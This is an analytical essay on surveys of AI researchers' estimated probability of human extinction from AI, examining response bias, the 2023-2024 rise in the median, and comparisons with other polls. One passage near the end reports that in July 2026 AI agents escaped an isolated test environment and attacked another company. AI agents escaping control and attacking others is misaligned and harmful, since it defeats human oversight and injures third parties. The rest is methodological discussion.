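It would take more selection in who responded for the 2024 survey's true median to be small, but the survey also had a lower response rate. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers on extinction or disempowerment were at or below 1 percent, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter were at or above 25 percent. For the true median to be about 1 percent, people who would answer more than 1 percent must have been three times as likely to respond as the others. Very little selection might be enough for the true median to be somewhat below 10 percent. Because only about 10 percent of those invited responded, the answers alone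 can only narrow the share of all invitees who would say 10 percent or more to between about 5 and 95 percent.

### People who left after seeing the questions

Too few participants in the 2023 survey left the five-outcome question unanswered for dropout to explain the 5 percent median. Some critics suspect that unconcerned researchers started the survey and quit in disapproval when they saw questions about extinction, but only 74 of 2,778 participants, or 2.7 percent, gave no answer to the five-outcome question. If a fraction d of those who started had left before that question, and all of them would have answered below 5 percent, the corrected share answering 5 percent or more would be 0.578 × (1 − d). That share falls to one half only when d reaches 13.5 percent.

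The three direct extinction questions come later in the survey, so people had more time to drop out. But AI Impacts calculates in its FAQ that the median would still be 5 percent even if everyone who quit or skipped these questions had been among the least concerned.

The 492 people who opened the survey without answering anything are more of a concern, because they could look at some of the questions before deciding whether to answer. If all of them left because they found the idea of an AI catastrophe silly, adding them back would bring the share at 5 percent or more down to 49 percent. But the share would stay above half unless at least 458 of the 492, or 93 percent, would have answered below 5 percent, compared with 42 percent of those who did answer. According to the FAQ, visitors could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first comes up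 on the third. Many of the 492 had probably left by then, perhaps because they were busy or had opened the link on a phone.

At least one prominent researcher read the questions and declined to take part because of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought that many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will exist. He could have been one of the 492 or have read the questions elsewhere, since AI Impacts publishes them.

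His case is evidence of selection by opinion, but the 492 non-respondents who opened the survey were only 3 percent of all non-respondents. The other 97 percent never opened it, so the questions can't have put them off unless they already knew the survey.

### What people could guess from the invitation

People who never opened the survey could judge it only by the emails. The emails didn't mention risk, so someone worried about extinction had no obvious reason to be keener to take part than someone excited about robots.

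The Harvard audience gives some idea of what can happen when people do know the topic. They had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, and their mean answer was about three times the researchers'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap, along with the different population, a change to the wording, the use of answer ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The gap therefore can't be used as an estimate of k, but it shows why AI Impacts was right to keep the invitation vague.

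A vague invitation doesn't hide the topic from people who recognise the organisers' names in the email, and AI Impacts is well known among people who worry about AI. The earlier surveys had also received a lot of press coverage by 2023, although Grace says in the FAQ that the pages linked in the email don't emphasise extinction. A researcher who remembered the headlines could guess that the survey would ask about it. Knowing the topic might attract worried researchers who want to be counted or sceptics who want to lower the result, and Christiano thought it was unclear which effect would be larger.

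In 2022, Grace sent small batches of invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning about extinction from AI. Some invitations had no logo. Response rates were similar across the combinations of logos, and the differences between affiliations looked like noise. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the email as she went.

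Even a careful version of this test would be incomplete, because it measures how many people reply but not which people. If a logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the sample would be more worried. Detecting this would require comparing the answers between logos as well.

The other evidence on recognition is indirect. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was the same 5 percent and the response rate was higher. In the 2024 survey, four people mentioned Grace's first name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Recognition should be stronger among researchers educated in the United States than among those educated in Asia, but the Asian group gave higher estimates of extinction. The organisers' reputation is therefore unlikely to have produced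 the 5 percent median by itself. It could still have contributed enough to matter, because a few extra replies per hundred invitations would be enough to produce a k of 1.4.

### Looking up the people who didn't answer

AI Impacts' most direct check was to compare random samples of 369 people who had answered in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. The team used public information online to work out each person's gender, region, citation count, doctorate start year and whether they worked in industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports where the two samples differed and how some of these groups answered.

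| Group | How well represented among respondents | How the group answered |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on extinction, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, against 58% of all respondents |
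| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median of 10% on extinction, against 5% for Europe and North America |

The paper's abstract overstates the similarity between groups when it describes most of them as responding at similar rates, since the figures include 61, 66 and 69 percent. Grace's FAQ gives the figures for women and Asia but omits the one for industry, which shows the largest difference.

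The effect of each of these gaps also depends on how differently the group answers. About one in ten of those invited were women. If women made up 8 percent of respondents and 12 percent of non-respondents, and their mean answer was 5 points lower than the men's, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points.

Correcting for the lower response rate among researchers from Asia has the opposite effect. Among respondents whose region is known, 39 percent had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If this group was 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, it makes up about 46 percent of the list. Its members gave extinction a higher probability and expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a sample with the right proportions would show slightly more worry. But this correction is also small. Even if the share of worried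 people were 10 points higher among Asian researchers than among the others, raising the Asian share of the sample from 39 to 46 percent would add less than one point to the overall share of worried people.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suggested weighting the answers so that replies from under-represented groups count for more. He expected this to make little difference, and the figures above support that.

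Critics have specifically raised seniority as a possible source of bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracts people with emptier inboxes or a strong wish to be heard, and therefore more junior people. Judging by the citation figures, she is probably right that respondents are more junior.

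Senior respondents are less worried than respondents overall, but only slightly when seniority is measured by citations. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56.3 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 57.8 percent of all respondents. The share falls further with years of experience, to 54.4 percent among those with at least five years in their field, 51.4 percent among those with at least ten and 48 percent among those with at least twenty. The paper concludes that seniority has little effect, which is true of citations but somewhat understates the decline with experience. Still, even if every non-respondent had ten or more years of experience and held the same views as respondents with that much experience, the share for the whole list would stay just above half.

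The traits that AI Impacts could look up are generally too weakly connected to opinions about extinction to produce much selection. Suppose half of the people on the list have a trait that makes them 1.64 times as likely to respond, about the size of the industry gap. Suppose also that 60 percent of people with the trait would answer 5 percent or more, compared with 50 percent of those without it. Then k would be 1.05. Several such traits, all shifting k in the same direction, would be needed to reach 1.4.

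The comparison between publication venues is less informative. Respondents who had published only at the four venues added in 2023 gave answers similar to those from NeurIPS and ICML. The two groups' dates for HLMI differed by about three months, and their dates for full automation of labor by about six years, which is a small gap for a forecast that reaches into the next century. This shows that the results aren't specific to researchers from two conferences. It also counts against the idea that people who remembered an earlier survey drove the results, since many of the newcomers would never have received one. But the published table covers only dates, not extinction. And if worried researchers were more likely to reply at all six venues, the results would be similar across venues but biased at all of them.

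None of these comparisons can show whether non-respondents hold different views about extinction, because AI Impacts could find out where they work but not what they think. Two professors of the same age and sex, at the same university and with the same number of citations, may disagree completely about AI, and only the more worried one may have replied.

### Whether interest in the subject brought people in

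Grace agrees that people who work professionally on preventing an AI catastrophe are probably more likely to take part in the survey. Some had written to ask whether their colleagues would be invited. Her rough upper limit on the share of respondents who do such work is 10.3 percent, the share who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The form defined that answer as having a particular interest in the subject.

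A worst-case calculation shows how little this group matters for the median. Assume that all 10.3 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and remove them completely. The share among the remaining respondents is

(57.8 − 10.3)/(100 − 10.3) = 53 percent.

The median is still 5 percent. So dedicated worriers could not have created it, even if none of them belonged in the sample.

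Grace's stronger argument is that the median was 5 percent among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". These people had discussed it a few times at most, so strong concern about extinction can hardly have been why they responded, and the $50 payment is a more likely reason. This is the best evidence against the simple version of the critics' claim, that activists flooded the survey.

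The size of this group is harder to determine. One of the paper's tables lists 621 respondents who had thought little about the subject and 1,113 who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". If these counts are right, about 40 percent of the participants had thought about the subject enough to have their own views, and the sample was much more interested in it than the figure of 10.3 percent suggests. But the same table contains the implausible figure of 71 percent, so the counts may also be wrong.

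Both checks also leave open a milder kind of selection, because a researcher can find "the future of AI progress" an appealing topic without having thought much about extinction. People who expect AI to become very powerful may enjoy such questions, while people who expect only modest improvements over the next decade may consider them a waste of time. The first group would probably give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, since either would require powerful technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that selection may favour researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Those researchers could also fear what AI will do, so this kind of selection is compatible with the critics' complaint.

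Selection of this kind could also affect the group of respondents who had thought little about the subject. Among people who had barely considered smarter-than-human machines, those who deleted the email may find the idea less plausible than those who answered.

### People who refuse on principle

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could quickly say why. Only 12 people out of many thousands used it. Two of the 12 said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent the results they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Grace infers that something like 10 percent of non-respondents may stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts it is that many. She expects the effect on the survey's results to be small.

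Suppose that 10 percent of non-respondents to the 2023 survey refused on principle and would all have answered below 5 percent, while the others resemble the respondents. The share of the whole list answering 5 percent or more would then be 53 percent instead of 58, so Grace is right that the effect is small. But if 16 percent of non-respondents were refusers, the share would fall to one half. The poll's result of two out of 12, or 17 percent, is compatible with anything from about 2 to 48 percent, so it can't show whether the true proportion of refusers is above or below 16 percent.

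Some sceptics do respond. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he had taken part and later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, which would be a little surprising if people with such views were avoiding the survey in large numbers.

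Together, the checks make a k of 3 very hard to believe and a k of 2 unlikely. They can't distinguish 1 from 1.5, and whether most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of something like extinction depends on where k lies in that range. It could also be below 1, because the one regional gap that goes with a clear difference of opinion makes the sample less worried. A reasonable guess is that 40 to 65 percent of the researchers on the list would have answered 5 percent or more. It is therefore safe to say that a large share of AI researchers see at least that much risk, and probably most do.

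Better evidence wouldn't be very expensive. In the 2023 payment trial, people who responded without payment presumably cared more about the topic than those who were offered $50, so comparing the two groups' early answers would show whether researchers who are more interested in the topic are also more worried. People who replied only after several reminders could also stand in for those who never replied. If they gave lower probabilities than early respondents, that would suggest that non-respondents would have lowered the result.

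The best test would be to go back to a random sample of non-respondents and get most of them to answer. Replies from 300 people would give the share who put the probability at 5 percent or more to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a k of 1.5 most of the time. lilly suggested something similar, with a smaller sample and payments of $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 in 2022 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". A follow-up might get more replies by asking for less time, for instance with a single question in the body of an email.

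## Comparing one survey year with another

A biased sample can still show whether opinion is changing, provided the bias stays the same. If worried researchers are k times as likely to respond as their colleagues, dividing the odds that a respondent is worried in a later survey by the same odds in an earlier one gives

observed ratio = (k₂/k₁) × true ratio,

where k₁ belongs to the earlier survey and k₂ to the later one. If the two are equal, they cancel. A reader who distrusts the 5 percent figure could then still trust the trend, but only if both surveys put the same question to people from similar lists and got enough answers for a change to stand out from chance.

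### Which results are comparable

Answers to the five-outcome question can be compared from 2016 onward, and answers to the general extinction question from 2022. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on the same two conferences, so they match well apart from the growth of the field. Comparing 2022 with 2023 is harder for both questions because the number of venues grew from two to six. The 2023 and 2024 surveys used the same six venues, which makes them the best-matched pair in the series.

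The risk figures for 2024 come from press reports because AI Impacts' web page announcing the survey gives none. Portfolio's report is the most detailed. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same main results, rounded, but presents the 1,489 answers as responses to one question, when they are the combined answers to the three versions of the extinction question. Neither report gives a 2024 result for the five-outcome question, so the longest comparison ends in 2023.

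| Question and measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad"), median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Five-outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Five-outcome, gave at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% | – |
| General extinction, median | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction, mean | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Three extinction versions, mean | Not asked | – | 16.6% | 18.2% |
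| Three extinction versions, gave at least 10% | Not asked | – | 47% | 51% |
| Three extinction versions, gave at least 25% | Not asked | – | – | 26% |

The combined 2023 figures for the three versions are averages weighted by the number of answers to each. Weighting the versions equally would hardly change these figures, so it matters little that the press reports don't give the number of people who got each version in 2024.

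Comparing answers to different questions across survey years produces false trends. The 5 percent from 2016 and the 10 percent from 2024 come from different questions, so they don't show that fear of extinction doubled in eight years. The same method could also show no change since 2022, when the loss-of-control question already had a median of 10 percent.

### Why the median doubled while the mean hardly moved

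On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median moved more because answers cluster at 5 and 10 percent, so a small shift in the answers can move it from one to the other.

Imagine 100 respondents lined up by their answers. In 2023, about 47 of them gave 10 percent or more and 53 gave less. The 50th and 51st people in the line both said 5, so the median was 5 percent. Now let four of those who said 5 say 10 instead. Only 49 people are left below 10, the 50th and 51st both say 10, and the median has doubled. The other 96 people haven't changed their answers at all, and the mean has gone up by

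4 × (10 − 5)/100 = 0.2 percentage points.

When nearly all the answers near the middle are 5 or 10 percent, the median is usually 5 percent if fewer than half of respondents gave 10 or more, and 10 percent if more than half did. It can't show anything in between. The share who gave at least 10 percent is more informative. Across the three extinction versions, that share rose slightly, from 47 to 51 percent, passing the halfway point at which the median usually changes from 5 to 10 percent.

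The same change in opinion looks like an increase of 100 percent in the median, 13 percent in the mean and 9 percent in the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more. A headline saying that fears had doubled would be based only on the median. Portfolio's summary says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance, but that was already close to true a year earlier.

The four imaginary converts raise the mean by only 0.2 points, but the real mean rose by 2.1. If only four people in a hundred had changed their answers, each would have had to go from 5 to nearly 60 percent. More likely, answers rose more widely, including among people who were already above 10 percent. Comparing the share who gave at least 25 percent in each year would help to check this. That share was 26 percent in 2024, but the 2023 share still has to be counted, which anyone could do from the public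 data.

### How much of the change could be chance

The new median, like the old one, depends on a narrow margin. The 51 percent figure comes from 1,489 answers and has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the true share of researchers who would answer 10 percent or more could easily be below half. In that case, the median would most likely be 5 percent. Even if the true share is exactly 51 percent, roughly one in five repeats of the survey would find fewer than half of respondents at 10 percent or more.

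The evidence for a rise in the share is stronger. The difference between 47 and 51 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 1 time in 100. The mean across the three versions rose by 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 3 times in 100. The people who answered in 2024 therefore probably came from a slightly more worried group than those who answered in 2023.

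The 2022 survey is much less help. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question that year, and their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. The margin of error for their mean is

1.96 × 24/√149 ≈ 3.9 points,

so 15.7 percent could stand for anything from about 12 to 20 percent. The 162 answers to the loss-of-control question, with a mean of 20.5 percent, have a margin of about 4 points as well.

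The 2022 median is just as imprecise. A 95 percent interval for the median of 149 answers runs from about the 63rd answer in the sorted list to the 87th. If opinion was distributed as it was in 2023, the sorted answers would change from 5 to 10 percent at around the 80th, so the interval includes both numbers. Nearly a quarter of samples of 149 people from the 2023 population would have had a median of 10 percent. If AI Impacts had drawn such a sample in 2022, the series would have read 10, 5, 10, showing a fall as well as a rise.

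Answers to the general question don't establish a trend from 2022 onward. The mean answer rose by 2.6 points between 2022 and 2024, but chance would produce a gap of that size more than one time in five. The evidence for growing worry on this question comes almost entirely from comparing 2023 with 2024.

### Changes that the median missed

On the five-outcome question, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the distribution of answers changed considerably.

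The share who gave such an outcome at least a 50 percent probability rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. This rise would be hard to attribute to chance even if only half of the 352 participants in 2016 had answered the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The drop in the share is more than four times its standard error and more than twice as large as the rise on the extinction questions a year later. The median did not change because fewer than half of respondents gave at least 10 percent in either year.

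This fall is hard to read as growing confidence that AI will turn out well, because the mean for "extremely good" also fell, from 24 to 23 percent, and the mean on the general extinction question rose by half a point. The new venues may have brought in respondents less inclined to extreme answers. If so, the mean on the general question should also have fallen, although with only 149 answers in 2022, a fall of about three points could have gone undetected. Half of the 2023 respondents first rated worrying scenarios, which may also have affected their answers.

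Whatever the cause, answers to two questions about nearly the same disaster changed differently over the same fourteen months. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 rise, because the press has reported that year's figures only for the extinction questions. If answers to the five-outcome question also rose, the case for a real shift in opinion would be considerably stronger.

### Who was in the 2024 sample

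The wider list of venues can't explain the rise from 2023 to 2024, since the list was the same in both years. But the papers came from a new year, so some authors had left the survey pool and others had joined it.

The share of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance may have risen from 47 to 51 percent because more of them were from Asia, where authors gave higher estimates in 2023, but this would require a very large change in the sample. Even if that share was 10 points higher among respondents from Asia than among everyone else, the Asian group would have to grow from 39 to about 80 percent of respondents to account for the rise.

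The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies probably lowered the 2024 estimates, if it had any effect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees came from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. If people who expect explosive growth also see more danger in it, a sample with fewer company researchers should give lower estimates of extinction, but the 2024 estimates were higher. Twenty-five interviews are too few to confirm this, and they took place months after the survey.

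The lower response rate is a more serious rival explanation, because a small change in who replied would be enough to produce the whole rise. The odds of a respondent giving a probability of at least 10 percent were 47 to 53 in 2023 and 51 to 49 in 2024, an increase by a factor of about 1.2. This could have happened without any researcher becoming more worried if the ratio of the more worried researchers' response rate to the others' also grew by a factor of 1.2. If the 2023 respondents were typical of the field, about 11 percent of the more worried researchers and about 9 percent of the others would have replied in 2024.

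The lower response rate could plausibly have produced a more worried sample, since the people willing to fill in much the same questionnaire a second time may be those with a strong interest in the subject. But the response rate also fell between 2022 and 2023, when answers to the five-outcome question became less pessimistic, so a falling response rate doesn't necessarily have this effect.

### Whether researchers changed their minds

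Other answers also changed in 2024. According to Portfolio, the year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2042, and the corresponding year for the automation of all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098. Measured from the time of each survey, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner also expects people to have less time to learn to control it, and might well raise her estimate of the danger.

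However, the link between earlier HLMI dates and higher extinction estimates was weak the last time the dates moved. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years, but the mean on the general extinction question rose by only half a percentage point. Researchers can apparently come to expect much faster progress in AI without becoming noticeably more afraid of it. A sample with more AI enthusiasts would also produce earlier dates, so the 2024 dates don't rule out response rates as the explanation.

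Answers to policy questions are mixed. Portfolio reports that support for a "much slower" global pace of AI development grew from 5 to 9 percent, but in 2024, 34 percent of respondents would be most optimistic with slower progress and the same share preferred faster progress. The share who want more research on AI safety was 72 percent, close to the 70 percent for 2023 in *Thousand Authors*, a set of university course slides on that survey. If views did change, they may have changed most among people who were already worried, which would also fit the mean rising by more than the crossing of the halfway line requires.

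A small real increase in worry is probably part of the explanation, but these surveys can't separate it from a small change in who responded. The best test would compare the answers of people who took part in both 2023 and 2024. There should be a fair number of them, because the same researchers often publish year after year, and newcomers to the list could not account for any change in their answers. The test would still have to allow for repeat respondents being unusual, and it could include only those who were randomly assigned the same version of the extinction question both times.

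### The age of the newest answers

Respondents answered the survey in December 2024, before any of the events described here, but readers saw the results in September 2026, during a new argument about extinction, and could easily mistake them for a reaction to it. According to SMARTmania, the argument had grown since July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, reported by the Los Angeles Times, that AI companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control.

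Portfolio concludes that the worry in the news had existed among researchers for years, and old data can support that conclusion. The survey can't show how many researchers share the worry now. An accurate sentence about the new result would therefore say that AI researchers "gave" a median of 10 percent in December 2024, rather than that they "give" or "now believe" it.

The history of the series offers only limited support for assuming that the figure is much higher today. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the second and third surveys, and changed what most people thought AI could do. Researchers' forecast dates for AI milestones moved sharply, but their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed about the same. The events of 2026 might have a stronger effect on that estimate because they involve systems that escaped their operators' control. Finding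 out would require a new survey with the same wording.

A newer poll can't fill the gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted online in early October 2026. Of these, 9.7 percent expected an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, and 48.5 percent expected a fairly good or very good one. The first number is close to the 9 percent mean for "extremely bad" in the 2023 ESPAI only by coincidence. Each Cybernews respondent picked a single expected effect, so 9.7 percent is a share of people, about ten of them, while the ESPAI figure is an average probability. The Cybernews poll also accepted preprint authors from anywhere, and with 103 answers its margin of error is close to 10 points for a share near one half.

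## Comparing the result with surveys of other groups

Other surveys on how badly AI might turn out have produced median estimates ranging from 2 percent to around 50 percent. One large survey found that only 3 percent of AI researchers name existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster, as their main worry. Most of these surveys differ from ESPAI in both whom they asked and what they asked, so it takes some work to tell which difference caused the gap in results.

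### The five-outcome question in other hands

The closest another team has come to repeating ESPAI is a survey from autumn 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The team surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, recontacted everyone who had answered the 2016 survey, and reused that survey's five-outcome question. The 373 people who answered gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2 percent and a mean of 7 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent in 2016.

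Medians can jump between popular answers, but that probably doesn't fully explain this difference. If the median is 2 percent, at most half of the respondents can have answered 5 percent or more. In 2023, 57.8 percent did, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 200. Either researchers at these two conferences were a little less worried in 2019 than the wider group was in 2023, or the 2019 survey drew a less worried sample. Any claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent risk should account for this result.

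The question also concerned less capable machines, which may well seem less dangerous. Most respondents in 2019 read a definition of "human-level machine intelligence" that requires machines to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task better than human workers, and at lower cost.

The people from the 2016 survey saw the old definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between that group's answers and everyone else's. But the test compared overall scores, calculated by rating each outcome from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and weighting it by its probability. Moving 3 percentage points of probability from "neutral" to "extremely bad" lowers that score by only 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. At most 84 people saw the old definition, so the test could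 easily have missed a difference of the size that matters here.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that offered nearly the same five options as ESPAI, but gave "existential catastrophe" as the example of "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. That figure is the sum of two means, 13 percent for "on balance bad" and 18 percent for "extremely bad", so the comparable ESPAI figure is the sum of its means, which was 27 percent in 2023.

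The 170 answers came from four groups with very different views. People who had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, gave "extremely bad" a mean probability of 24 percent. The mean was 18 percent among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8 percent among the field's 100 most cited authors, and 6 percent among members of the Greek AI association.

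Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical groups, but by their own account the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work. A better distinction is between people who had chosen to spend several days at conferences on the nature and prospects of general AI, which Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted, and the other two groups, who simply worked in the field. Many of the philosophers were critical of claims that AI would progress easily, but they still gave a high number. These positions are consistent because respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist.

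The conference groups also replied far more often. Among those invited, 65 percent of the AGI attendees and 49 percent of the philosophy attendees answered, compared with 29 percent of the most cited authors and 10 percent of the Greek association. The two most worried groups therefore supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Weighting each group by the number of people invited gives a mean for "extremely bad" of

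(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8)/549 ≈ 12 percent,

and turns "one in three" into about one in four. The Greek members and the most cited authors together average about 7 percent, the same as the mean in 2019.

A minority of computer scientists were worried about AI long before either poll. Müller and Bostrom recall that the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists around 1972. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

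### Language researchers and a catastrophe like nuclear war

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, just as the second ESPAI was starting, and asked respondents to agree or disagree with a list of statements. One was that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 respondents who had published enough to count, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. The figure leaves out those who declined to take a side.

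The 36 percent is a share of respondents and can't be converted into a probability, because each respondent decides whether "plausible" means at least a 1 percent chance, a 20 percent chance or something else. In ESPAI's 2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and 9 percent gave them at least a 50 percent chance. If the language researchers held the same views, 36 percent of them would agree only if the typical cut-off for "plausible" were roughly between 10 and 50 percent. That seems high for such a weak word, so the language researchers were probably somewhat less worried, or took the wording about AI "decisions" to exclude many scenarios.

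Some respondents objected to that wording because AI systems don't make decisions in their own right, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. Others thought all-out nuclear war was too extreme a threshold and would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude from the second complaint that 36 percent understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. That is reasonable for harm in general, but these respondents indicated that they did not expect a catastrophe on that scale.

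Women (46 percent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 percent) agreed more often than the average respondent. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, women expected less extreme outcomes than men did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the groups AI already harms most may be more pessimistic about controlling it later. If so, many who agreed may have been thinking of careless use of fairly ordinary systems. Respondents would be unlikely to think of that when asked about machines that can do every task.

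The sample also has weaknesses. The team advertised the survey openly on Twitter, in mailing lists and at a conference, and 37 percent of respondents found it through Twitter. People from the United States made up 58 percent of the sample but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association.

### The survey in which 3 percent named existential risk

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey that seems to contradict ESPAI. The team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,260 responses, more than any ESPAI has had. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk.

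The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse through error or bad judgement (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and job losses (7.1 percent). About 5 percent of respondents worried most about hype. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, draws a strong conclusion in the title of an article on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

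The share of people who name extinction as their main worry doesn't show how likely they think it is, because the question allows only one answer. If a hundred researchers each gave extinction a 5 percent chance, 97 of them could still name something else as their main worry without contradicting themselves. Someone who gave it only a 1 percent chance might name it because so much is at stake.

In the UCL survey, respondents were much less likely to name a concern in an open question that allowed one answer than to tick it on a list that allowed several. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77 percent ticked misinformation on the list and 65 percent ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, 8.8 percent named misinformation and 4 percent named privacy. These low figures don't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation. If the same ratios held for existential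 risk, which 3 percent named in the open question, between about a quarter and a half of researchers would have ticked it on a list. The ratios may not carry over, but the 3 percent figure doesn't rule out much wider concern.

The comparison also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, is a separate category with 4 percent. Some of these people may have been thinking of the disaster that ESPAI's loss-of-control question describes, and others of a badly designed system for approving loans. Even if all of them were counted under existential risk, that category would reach at most 7 percent, about the same as jobs. The malicious use category also overlaps with ESPAI, whose general extinction question covers deliberate misuse. But one respondent in that category wrote that they were not worried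 about rogue superintelligence, so it would be wrong to count the whole category as existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 87 percent of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9 percent think the risks are greater. This fits ESPAI, in which many respondents who expected good outcomes on balance still saw some risk of an extremely bad one. They discuss another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

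### What the two teams hold against each other

The UCL team objects that ESPAI treats researchers as oracles. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain people are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They have a point about the framing, because an open question shows what researchers bring up unprompted, and ESPAI's extinction questions can't.

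AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey has the weaker method. It puts the response rate at 4 percent, and criticises the team for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys and not reporting any effort to measure non-response bias. The team gives a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started, 5,318 finished and 4,260 were included in the analysis, so 4 percent is the correct rate for the responses analysed. The team did not pay participants and offered the survey only in English.

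AI Impacts also says that the choice of people to survey was not transparent. The 2026 paper largely answers this criticism. The team collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of a large preprint site, listed 165,226 authors, and invited a random sample of them. This list is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so some people on it work less closely with the technology than a typical NeurIPS author.

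However, a low response rate could hardly explain the 3 percent figure. Even if people whose main worry is existential risk had been a third as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would still be only between 8 and 9 percent. It is safe to conclude that existential risk is the main worry of only a small minority of AI researchers.

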